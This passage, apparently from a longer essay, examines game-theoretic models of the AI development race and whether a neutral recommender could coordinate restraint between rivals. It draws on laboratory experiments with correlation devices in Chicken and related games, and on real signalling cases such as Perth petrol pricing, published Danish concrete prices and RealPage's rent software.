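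*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, uses a probability of disaster instead of a fixed cost. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets zero. A sole builder wins a prize with probability 1 − *q* and loses control with probability *q*, which is a disaster for everyone. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *q* passes 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, when *q* passes 1%. The post partly replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". On the post's assumptions, that would be right only if disaster were no worse than winning is good.

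*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the crossover from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But the confidence needed for restraint does. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and its probability is 20%. A player needs to be 44% sure that its rival will hold back if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 62% sure if losing is three times as bad. The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable because a country a few months behind might never catch up. In this model, that fear cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes mutual restraint harder to achieve.

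### A race against a moving safety threshold

Real developers adjust their speed as they go, and the danger depends partly on how quickly safety research advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model both in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the hazard rate never falls as the firm gets further above the threshold.

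A firm's profit grows by a proportion *α* for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by a smaller proportion *β* for each unit of its rival's. A firm can race, which means moving at full speed, or pace, which means moving at speed *g* to stay level with the threshold.

If both firms race instead of pacing, the profits of each grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but both face the risk of disaster. Below that level of hazard, racing is worth more to both. A leader whose rival will race regardless faces a different comparison. Slowing to the threshold for a while costs it (1 − *g*)*α* in growth, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. It will slow only if the hazard is higher than that. The two cutoffs create three regions:

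- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from level positions at the threshold is not.
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms respond to the current position, not to how they reached it. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth the same as under the rising hazard.

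Faster safety progress favours pacing. The table uses *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, as in the paper's illustrations, and a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing |

Higher risk and more patience also favour pacing, but safety progress alone may not be enough. When risk rises in proportion to distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

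A recommender would be most useful in the middle of the three risk regions in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which does not itself include one. In the low-risk region, either firm can guarantee itself the value of mutual racing by racing, and that value exceeds the value of permanent pacing, so neither would follow advice to pace. In the high-risk region, perpetual racing is already unstable, so advice has less to add. In the middle region, both firms do better by pacing, but each has good reason to race if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, mutual pacing from level positions at the threshold is worth 0.40 per unit of a firm's initial profit, and mutual racing is worth about 0.345. But a leader facing a rival that keeps racing would get only 0.340 by slowing until the rival caught up and then racing, so it would rather race from the start. To slow down,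 it needs reason to believe that the rival will stop racing once the two are level.

The advice also has to be more detailed than "both pace". In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. But if the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader races on, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. A recommendation that would work early in a race could therefore fail later.

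### When rivals cannot see each other

Companies usually have more capable models in their laboratories than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag before the firm deploys it, and affects profits and risk only once deployed. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead before its rival notices. For intermediate levels of risk, pacing is no longer an equilibrium if the lag exceeds a certain length. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

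The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, safety advancing at half of full speed and the discount rate in the paper's example, it is about seven times as long at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. When the hazard is only a little above the lower cutoff, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so a short period of undetected cheating is enough to make pacing unattractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. The same arrangement would help a recommender, because a company that cannot see what its rival is doing has less reason to keep following advice.

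Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may be an irrational type that never stops. When each firm wants to stop if the other does, every equilibrium ends in disaster if there is little trust. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. As trust becomes high, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks towards zero.

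A recommender could again matter most in the middle zone. Better monitoring can backfire there, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. If both firms wait, neither stops, so more transparency can destroy the equilibrium with early stopping until detection becomes fast enough to restore it. A recommender might help by naming the firm that should stop first, much as it decides who yields in Chicken.

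### Repeated rounds

The impossibility proof for the prisoner's dilemma applies only to a single round. If the companies may meet again, racing now can make later cooperation less likely, so pacing is no longer dominated.

Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*. Each company could adopt grim trigger, a plan to pace until the other races and then race forever. Two companies that follow it expect 7/(1 − *d*) each. A company that breaks it gets 9 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the plan is therefore an equilibrium if *d* is at least 2/9, or about 22%. Always racing is also an equilibrium, because a company gains nothing by pacing against a rival that always races.

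The choice between the two plans is a new game. If *d* is one half, two companies that use grim trigger expect 14 each, and two that always race get 0. If only one uses grim trigger, it expects −5 and its rival expects 9. This is a stag hunt, in which a company will choose grim trigger if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If *d* is only 0.3, that threshold rises to 83%. Repetition can thus turn a game in which advice is useless into one in which advice could select the better equilibrium.

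Cooperation is possible partly because nobody knows which round is the last. If both companies know, each will race in that round, so neither has anything to lose by racing in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

AGI may be such a last round. Abraham and colleagues therefore modify the repeated game so that it ends when one country develops AGI, which may happen in any round, and the countries earn smaller returns until then. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, grim trigger works as long as mutual pacing brings better interim returns than mutual racing. This condition is hard to meet if faster development also produces better products along the way. If AGI is almost certain to arrive in the current round, the threat of future punishment has little force, and cooperation requires that *c* exceed *v*, as in the single-round game.

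In Fudenberg and Koh's model with the safety threshold, if the risk is low enough for a threat of permanent racing to be credible, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing from level positions if and only if both firms value pacing at least as much as mutual racing. Root (2026) is less optimistic about repetition. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, and repeated play makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes shared risks that accumulate over time.

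In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played a race of uncertain length. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, while raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect. This fits the idea that people's choices depend more on what they expect a rival to do than on the size of the danger. The risk was private, though, so one player's recklessness could not hurt the other the way it would in a shared catastrophe.

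### If the leaders would rather race

A recommender cannot help if the people in charge prefer racing to mutual restraint, because there would then be no better equilibrium for it to select. Some official language suggests that they do. The forum writer Alexander Müller quotes a US Department of War memo stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's emphasis on national leadership in AI and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin's call for 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

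Company leaders have also said the opposite. *Racing to Ruin* begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh think this suggests that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. Taken literally, that describes a stag hunt. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a race, and we can't tell from these answers what either man would do if he could secretly continue.

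A company's conduct does not show whether it prefers racing, because a company that would rather pace but expects its rivals to race behaves the same way. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly in the participants' own interest, however loudly they say they are racing. Role-playing exercises give some reason to distrust what companies say about safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop game about AI development, in which teams playing technology firms often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only from government intervention, and deception was common even after agreements. However, these findings rest on the recollections of the people who ran the game, and the players had no real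 companies to lose.

Leaders may also disagree about the danger enough to be playing different games. In the forum post's model, suppose that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that losing is half as bad as winning is good. A leader who puts the probability of disaster below about 2.7% prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, which is Deadlock. Between 2.7% and 10%, the leader faces a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% a stag hunt. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly given figures of 10% or more, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that the risk is "not zero". A recommendation to pace would fail if the leader of one important developer put the probability below 10%, even if all the other developers wanted to follow it.

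Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even leaders who fear a catastrophe will race. If a disaster would hurt the winner and the loser equally, it lowers the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, so the comparison between them depends only on the prize. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it. Tan finds that this region grows as the catastrophe becomes worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off.

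Tan presents this as a correction to the RAND model, which describes a choice made before the race begins. Yet the same cancellation occurs in the RAND model. When the rival is racing, a country bears the cost *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels and racing is better. *c* doesn't cancel in every case because both countries might hold back, and then neither bears it. The disagreement is therefore about whether both countries can still hold back once a race is under way. Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. If that is right, each side would have to believe something false about the other to follow a recommendation to pace. Tan instead proposes changing the payoffs, through legal liability for disasters and an agreement to share the winner's prize.

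Racing may not be good for anyone else, even when both firms prefer it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain. The public might therefore have reason to want a slower pace in the low-risk region, where both firms prefer to race. A recommender could advise pacing on the public's behalf, but neither firm would have any reason to comply.

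## Whether people follow recommendations in laboratory games

A recommendation works only if each player expects the others to follow their own recommendations, and players can't derive that expectation from the payoffs alone. Economists have therefore tested correlation devices on paid volunteers, mostly in versions of Chicken. The choices in these games correspond to racing and pacing, but the volunteers usually see neutral labels such as X and Y.

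### Four devices for one game

Duffy and Feltovich recruited 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, to play Chicken with the payoffs of the running example. Each person played 40 rounds against changing, anonymous partners, 20 of them with private recommendations and 20 without. The experimenters read out the probabilities a computer used to draw the recommendations, checked everyone's understanding with a quiz and said that following the recommendations was optional. Participants were paid a dollar for each point they earned in two randomly chosen rounds.

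Each group played with one of four devices. The first was the three-card pack, and the second was the coin toss that tells one player to race and the other to pace. The third, the bad device, recommends mutual racing 20% of the time. The fourth, a tempting device, recommends mutual pacing 80% of the time but is not an equilibrium.

| Device | Advice followed | Matches expected if players ignored the advice | Advice followed in last five rounds | Average payoff | Payoff if everyone obeyed |
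|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cards | 73% | 53% | 76% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
| Coin toss | 67% | 50% | 70% | 5.65 | 6.00 |
| Bad device | 54% | 48% | 53% | 5.18 | 4.80 |
| Tempting device | 60% | 58% | 51% | 5.35 | 6.80 |
| No device | – | – | – | 5.39 | – |

People who ignore advice still match it some of the time. Players who mix independently in this game pace 60% of the time, so they will seem to follow a device that nearly always recommends pacing, even if none of them read its messages. The tempting device's 60% follow rate is hardly better than that. Its subjects followed advice to pace about three-quarters of the time in the early rounds and little more than half the time by the end.

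The subjects were therefore not just trying to please the experimenters. They also largely disregarded the bad device, although obeying it was the best reply to a partner who obeyed. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people will follow a device only if it is an equilibrium and improves on what they could get without it. A referee suggested that subjects may instead have followed the devices with easier arithmetic. The three cards and the coin toss only require reasoning with probabilities of zero, one half and one, while the other two devices involve thirds and ninths. The devices with easier arithmetic were also the equilibria that paid well, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

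The payoffs were less encouraging than the rates of obedience. Average payoffs did not differ significantly between the four devices. Subjects earned 5.44 a round with the three cards and 5.39 with no device, and that gain is about 6% of the improvement that full obedience would have brought. The coin toss achieved about 43% of its possible improvement. Even with full obedience, payoffs would differ only modestly between the devices, and four sessions per device give a statistical test little power, so the test could have missed a small but real benefit. But a device needs both players to follow its recommendations, and both followed the three cards in only 53% of pairings.

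Following the advice did at least help the individual player. At the rates in the experiment, a player told to pace by the three cards faced a partner who paced about half the time, and racing becomes attractive only when the partner paces more than 60% of the time. Subjects who followed the three cards or the coin toss more often also tended to make better choices, given what their partners did, but this was not true of the other two devices.

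### Doubt about the other player

Subjects ignored at least a quarter of the advice, even with the best-performing devices. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, set out to distinguish two reasons. People may doubt that their partner will comply, or they may care about the partner's payoff and dislike the result the device proposes.

Duffy and Feltovich's version of Chicken pays a player 48 for racing while the other paces, 39 if both pace, 9 for pacing while the other races, and 3 if both race. On three draws in four, the device recommends that one player race and the other pace. On the rest, it recommends that both pace. If both players always followed the recommendations, each would earn about 31 on average, roughly 50% more than if they mixed independently. Duffy and Feltovich report that subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned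 much more than they would have by mixing, though less than if they had always followed them.

Cason and Sharma then replaced the human partner with a program that always obeyed, and compliance rose. This might have been because people feel no envy or sympathy towards a program, so in a further treatment another person received whatever the program earned. The subjects still played the correlated equilibrium. Cason and Sharma conclude that people had disobeyed because they did not know what their partners expected, not because of how they felt about the partners' earnings.

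On this account, players who disobey recommendations often do so to protect themselves. A player who suspects that their partner will ignore a recommendation may have good reason to ignore it too, so evidence that others comply should increase compliance.

*An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination* (Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa, 2024), a later and larger study, complicates this. It had 838 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, play Chicken once, with no practice rounds. Racing alone paid 50, mutual pacing 40, yielding to a racer 10, and mutual racing nothing. The instructions explained that following the advice pays only if the partner also follows it. About 74% of participants followed it.

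The experimenters told some participants that their partner preferred the same painter as they did, Klee or Kandinsky, and told others that their partner preferred the other painter. Some participants learned nothing about their partner, and some played a computer that always followed the recommendations. None of these variations, including the computer partner, made a detectable difference.

Participants followed advice to pace about 20 percentage points more often than advice to race. Against the computer, a player told to race was certain to get 50 by racing or 40 by pacing, yet only about half of those players raced. If they believed the instructions, doubt about the partner cannot explain this. Aldama and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand or did not believe that the computer was certain to comply, and that cautious people then chose the action that avoids the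 worst outcome. The game lasted only one round, so participants never saw the computer comply, and telling people that the other side will comply may do little until they have seen it happen.

### Advice to yield

In Chicken, people often follow advice to give way more readily than advice to press on. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) designed a game to examine this difference in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*. A player gets 17 for racing while the other paces, 14 if both pace, 11 for pacing while the other races, and 2 if both race. With these payoffs, a public coin toss and the private three cards both give players 14 on average, and no other correlated equilibrium gives a higher average. At the University of York, 48 people played 20 rounds with each device.

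Subjects followed 78% of recommendations from the coin toss and 72% of those from the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The clear difference was in advice to pace, which they followed 88% of the time with the coin toss and 75% with the cards. After a coin toss, a player told to pace knows the partner was told to race, so the player would lose 9 points by racing if the partner obeys. With the cards, the partner might be pacing, so the player would lose only 3 points on average by racing.

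These rates also need to be compared with independent mixing. Players who mix independently in this game pace 75% of the time, and subjects followed the cards' advice to pace at the same rate. Bone and colleagues ran no treatment without a device, so it is unclear how much of that pacing came from the advice. Subjects' response to the advice to race is better evidence that they used the cards, because they followed it 65% of the time, while players who mix independently race only 25% of the time.

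Players who pace when the device tells them to race undermine it, even though someone who wants a slower race may welcome them. A player told to pace holds back for fear that the partner is racing, and that fear weakens if players told to race often pace instead. With the three cards in the running example, a player told to pace does better by racing if more than a fifth of those told to race hold back and everyone else complies. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, 26% of those told to race held back. Pacing remained the better reply only because about as many of the subjects told to pace raced.

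People's willingness to yield also depends on how much worse they do than the other player. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested this on 288 people at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. They used Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players prefer different outcomes but both get nothing unless they coordinate on one. A fair random draw determined which player was advised to take the favoured role and which to accept the unfavoured one.

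| Payoff in favoured role | Payoff in unfavoured role | How often players accepted the unfavoured role when told to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 84% |
| 13 | 7 | 79% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% |
| 7 | 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 1 | 47% |
| 13 | 1 | 41% |

Players told to take the favoured role did so about nine times in ten in every version. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute the results in the table to aversion to inequality. Some people would rather both players get nothing than take 1 while the other takes 13. That is probably part of the explanation, but greed would explain the results of the most unequal game almost as well. The favoured player failed to claim the 13 about 8% of the time, so the other player could expect about 1.08 on average from trying to take it and about 0.92 from yielding.

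Either motive is a problem for a recommender in a race with a large prize for coming first. The draw gave both players the same chance of the favoured role, but some unfavoured players still disobeyed once they knew the result. Anbarcı and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kurz and co-authors in which unequal odds of being favoured made little difference to compliance. Compensating whoever has to yield may therefore increase compliance more than making the draw fairer would.

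In a further set of rounds, the experimenters let one player in each pair decide whether the pair would receive advice. These players asked for it 78% of the time. Compliance with unfavourable advice was higher in these rounds. With payoffs of 7 and 1, it was 81%, compared with 58% before. Asking for advice may not explain the increase, because these rounds always came last, when everybody had more experience, and the players who asked were no more likely to follow the advice than their partners.

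People seem much less willing to commit in advance to whatever a device decides. *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta that offered subjects a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players commit before the device draws an outcome. Everyone would have earned more by committing than in the game's Nash equilibrium. Only a small and shrinking share of subjects chose the device, and in the main treatments most preferred to choose their own actions.

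### Who gives the advice, and in what words

In most of these experiments, a computer with no stake in what the players did gave the recommendations. *How effective is advice from interested parties?* (Kuang, Weber and Dana, 2007) varied the adviser's interests in a simpler game. Two players each choose a, b or c. If they match, each earns 6 points for a, 5 for b or 4 for c. Otherwise they earn nothing.

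Without advice, all 20 players chose a. When the experimenter recommended b, half of another 18 players chose b, although both partners would have done better with a. Kuang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. Van Huyck and colleagues found in 1992 that 48% of players followed advice to play a worse equilibrium, and Brandts and MacLeod found in 1995 that 31% did so in a different game. Evidently, a simple message that both players know they share can lead many people to a worse outcome, even though Duffy and Feltovich's subjects resisted bad recommendations from a more complicated device.

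Kuang and colleagues then added a third person, who made no choice and earned 5 points only if both players chose b. With no advice, 61% of players now chose b, presumably out of consideration for this person. When the third person recommended b, 63% chose it, so the researchers found no sign that this advice had any effect. When the same advice came from a student with no stake in the game, 81% chose b, and the share of pairs who both chose b rose from about a third to three-quarters. The groups were small, with 18 to 32 players each, and the differences only just pass a lenient statistical test.

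An adviser with no stake can be a machine. The legal scholars McAdams and Nadler reported in 2005 that in a Chicken-type game, a message pointing to one equilibrium made that outcome more likely, even when players could see that a mechanical spinner had picked it. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than the spinner only if that participant had been chosen as leader on merit.

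Players also need to agree on what a message means. Duffy, Lai and Lim tested this in 60 rounds of Battle of the Sexes. *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, by Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy, describes the design. Some pairs received direct recommendations that named an action, some received indirect messages that did not correspond to any action, and some received nothing. Friedman and colleagues report that pairs coordinated better with direct recommendations than with indirect messages.

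In economics, a sunspot is a public signal that guides behaviour without affecting anyone's payoffs. In 2005, Duffy and Fisher used a random announcement as a sunspot in a laboratory market, and it moved traders between a high-price and a low-price equilibrium. The announcement worked only when traders understood its wording in the same way. It was also more reliable when they submitted bids all at once than when they could watch each other's offers arrive, perhaps because offers reveal traders' intentions better than an announcement does.

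### Advice to take a risk together

In the stag hunt, a recommender could in theory bring about mutual pacing on every draw, but the experiments closest to that game are less encouraging than those with Chicken. Kuang and colleagues review several of them. Offerman and colleagues advised players to choose a cooperative but risky strategy, and 30% to 46% did so. In a group game run by Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, where the lowest effort determines what everyone gets, about 43% of players followed a predecessor's advice to aim for the best outcome. In other experiments, non-binding messages made players significantly more likely to choose the better equilibrium, but not all of them chose it.

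The risk appears to put people off following recommendations. In Kuang and colleagues' own game, where a mismatch costs the same whichever letter a player picks, 95% followed a neutral adviser who recommended the best option.

In the stag hunt of the running example, a company needs to be 5/7 sure that its rival will pace before pacing is worthwhile. If 43% of rivals follow the advice to pace and the rest split evenly between pacing and racing, about 71.5% will pace, barely above the 71.4% needed. If those who ignore the advice mostly race, too few rivals will pace to make the advice worth following.

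### When people design the device themselves

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) had subjects design the device instead of receiving its recommendations. Subjects set the probabilities of the recommendations it gave to two robot players, which calculated whether following each one was in their interest. Subjects earned money only if the robots would follow every recommendation, and they earned more when the worse-off robot's payoff was higher. Each subject had five attempts at each of five games.

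In Battle of the Sexes, 79% of subjects found the best device. In the prisoner's dilemma only 37% did, although the answer is simply to recommend the dominant action to both players, since the robots will follow no other recommendation. Many subjects kept recommending mutual cooperation after several failures. They could not attribute these failures to distrust or spite, because they knew that the robots were rational and maximized only their own payoffs.

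Subjects made a milder error in Chicken. In the two versions, 93% and 96% of them found some device that the robots would obey, but only 18% and 30% found the best one. On the whole, they recommended mutual restraint less often than the robots would have accepted. Anufriev and colleagues conclude that people handle randomness and correlation fairly well but struggle when the fair and efficient outcome conflicts with the players' incentives. A computer can avoid both errors if it knows the payoffs. But people would still have to approve the scheme, and the experiment suggests many would favour one that recommends more restraint than the players will accept.

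### Coordination without a mediator

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that players who respond to regret will approach the set of correlated equilibria without a mediator. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 274 people, who played eight blocks of 50 rounds, changing partners between blocks. Bars on the screen showed some players what they would have earned by choosing differently, and showed others the average each action had earned so far. Some players saw little else, while others also saw the payoff table and their partner's moves and earnings.

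About half of the subjects played Chicken, with payoffs of 600 for racing alone, 500 for mutual pacing, 200 for yielding and 100 for mutual racing. Pairs who saw little beyond their own regrets mostly settled into one player racing and the other yielding, which was the outcome in 85% of the later rounds. When players with the same regret display could also see their partner's moves and earnings, both paced in 58% of the later rounds. No correlated equilibrium of this game has both players pacing more than a third of the time, so these pairs paced together more often than any mediator could have recommended in equilibrium.

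They could do so because they met the same partner repeatedly, and a player who raced could expect the partner to race in return. The restraint had a drawback, since both players raced in another 17% of rounds. Average earnings were about 410, between the 400 that a coin toss would have given and the 433 from always following the three cards.

In a second game, where each player has three actions, a pair who mix independently get nothing in a third of rounds. The subjects got nothing in 15% to 22% of rounds, so they had learned to correlate their choices to some extent. Rivals who can watch each other over many rounds may therefore need a mediator less than the theory of single-round games suggests.

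### A few powerful rivals

Most of the experiments gave people at least 20 rounds to get used to a device, but a race to build a dangerous technology may offer only one. The single-round results suggest that practice is not essential, since about three-quarters of Aldama and colleagues' participants followed the advice at the first attempt. Practice matters more for detecting bad advice. Duffy and Feltovich's subjects needed time to learn that the tempting device was not worth obeying. Companies and governments employ people who can identify bad advice beforehand, so a designer should not count on them to obey a flawed scheme even once.

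Players in these experiments had at most a few dollars at stake, and larger stakes could make them more or less obedient. In Anbarcı and colleagues' table, players accepted the unfavoured role 58% of the time when it paid 1 and the favoured role paid 7. Adding 6 to both payoffs raised this to 79%, while adding 6 to the favoured role alone lowered it to 41%. A race with a huge prize and a catastrophic collision gives participants more to lose by disobeying, but also more reason to resent coming second. The laboratory results do not show which effect would be stronger.

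Nearly all of the subjects decided for themselves and faced one partner. If each of five companies followed its advice 73% of the time, independently of the others, all five would follow it only about a fifth of the time. At 95% each, all five would follow it about three-quarters of the time. An average across hundreds of strangers is also a poor guide to five particular companies, one of which may have already decided never to slow down. On the other hand, executives can meet, talk and watch what their rivals do, while most of the subjects could not learn who their partners were.

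The subjects also had little reason to doubt that the computer drew its recommendations with the probabilities the experimenters had announced. In that respect, the rates at which they followed recommendations are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for rivals who suspect each other of rigging the draw.

How often both sides race matters most when one collision could be irreversible. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, both sides did so in 16% of rounds with no device, 14% with the three cards and 11% with the coin toss, and neither the cards nor the coin ever recommended it.

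## Signals that have coordinated rivals in markets and disputes

Petrol retailers, landlords and governments have also followed signals that nobody could force them to follow, even though they know their rivals well and have far more to lose than laboratory volunteers. These cases are harder to interpret than the experiments because the sender often has interests of its own, and researchers have to infer the signal's effect from prices or settlements.

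### Petrol stations in Perth

In 2001 the government of Western Australia introduced Fuelwatch, a programme that makes petrol stations submit their next day's prices by 2 pm. The government publishes the prices online half an hour later, and the stations must charge them for 24 hours from 6 am. Competing chains therefore set their prices simultaneously each day, knowing every price the others have charged.

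In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) used these records to trace how the chains in Perth learned to raise prices together. Prices there moved in cycles, with a jump of about 11 cents a litre followed by days of undercutting. The jumps were hard to coordinate because a station that raised its price first risked losing sales to its rivals, which could gain customers by waiting. Byrne and de Roos cite an estimate that a station loses roughly 20% of its daily sales for each 1% it adds to its price.

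An oil price shock had broken up the cycle by April 2009. That month BP, which ran 22% of the stations, raised prices across its whole network on a Wednesday, and its rivals followed on the Thursday. This pattern lasted until August, when Caltex switched to Fridays and the other chains followed. BP kept raising its prices on Wednesdays for four more months, although this left it 10% to 15% more expensive than its rivals for two days each week. It then stopped, and the cycle became unstable.

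In March 2010 BP raised prices at 38 stations on a Thursday instead of a Wednesday. The next week the other three large chains all raised theirs on the Thursday, while BP went back to Wednesdays but raised prices at only some of its stations. From then on, the prices at those few stations signaled to the market both when to raise prices and by how much. Until August 2012, each large rival's typical Thursday price exactly matched BP's Wednesday price in at least 90% of weeks.

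BP also seems to have tested whether its rivals still needed the signal. About ten weeks after the first Thursday jump, it skipped its Wednesday rise again. Caltex still jumped on Thursday, but Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday. In the next two tests, both jumped on Thursday without the signal, and in August 2012 BP stopped signalling. The Thursday jumps continued, as did a second convention in which most of the large chains' stations cut prices by exactly two cents a day between jumps.

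Perth's average retail margin, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were rising in other Australian cities too. Compared with those cities, Perth's margin rose by 1 to 3.5 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on the baseline period Byrne and de Roos use.

The study cannot rule out that the companies also talked on the phone. But BP's rivals followed its price increases gradually and at different speeds, which fits learning from prices better than a single secret deal. Each rival had reason to follow because it could expect the others to raise prices too, and because undercutting them risked another price war. *Learning to coordinate* (Rahman 2016), which discusses an early version of the study, describes the threat of price wars as an implicit part of the coordination.

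Unlike the mediator with the cards, BP was a player, and its signals were costly to it. Its four months of high prices on Wednesdays were therefore evidence that it meant to lead. A neutral recommender's announcement costs nothing to make, so rivals might take longer to believe it.

Learning from signals can also be slow and destructive. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers who went through three years of price wars and experiments before a new signalling system brought stable profits. Perth's authorities had expected the once-a-day pricing rule to help shoppers, but according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, it left retailers less to bargain over, so Perth settled much faster than Melbourne.

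### Published prices for Danish concrete

Denmark's Competition Council made a similar mistake, without any firm taking the lead. Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete published their list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. The Council thought builders would bargain harder if they knew what others really paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants and publish them, plant by plant, about once a quarter.

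Between January and October 1994, average prices of the two grades rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) considers explanations other than coordination. Construction was recovering from a slump, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. The industry also had spare capacity, since in 1987 it had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using about 41% of its capacity. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and the price of cement fell.

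Albaek and colleagues conclude that the publication of firms' prices itself weakened competition. When firms share an understanding that they will keep prices high, one can cheat by secretly offering a discount. Once rivals can look up what that firm charged, they can respond, so the discount wins fewer orders. Quick detection supports pacing in the same way in Fudenberg and Koh's race with a safety threshold.

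The regional pattern supports this explanation. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the sampled plants supplied nearly the whole local market, and firms' prices there converged. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the council sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. However, the published series begins in January 1994, so it cannot show whether prices were already rising before then. The council stopped publishing in 1996, after noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

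### Software that recommends rents

RealPage, a software company in Texas, comes closest to the recommender in the earlier examples. It privately recommends rents to competing landlords, who are free to ignore its recommendations. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that landlords used one of its pricing algorithms for nearly one in four US apartments in multifamily buildings.

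The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how RealPage's software worked before the government intervened. Two products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, drew on confidential records from the landlords who used them, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. A third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied on data that landlords entered themselves. AI Revenue Management used models to predict how many people would apply for an apartment and how many tenants would renew, and combined these forecasts with other inputs to recommend a rent. The department alleged that rules called "guardrails" overrode the models in ways that tended to raise rents.

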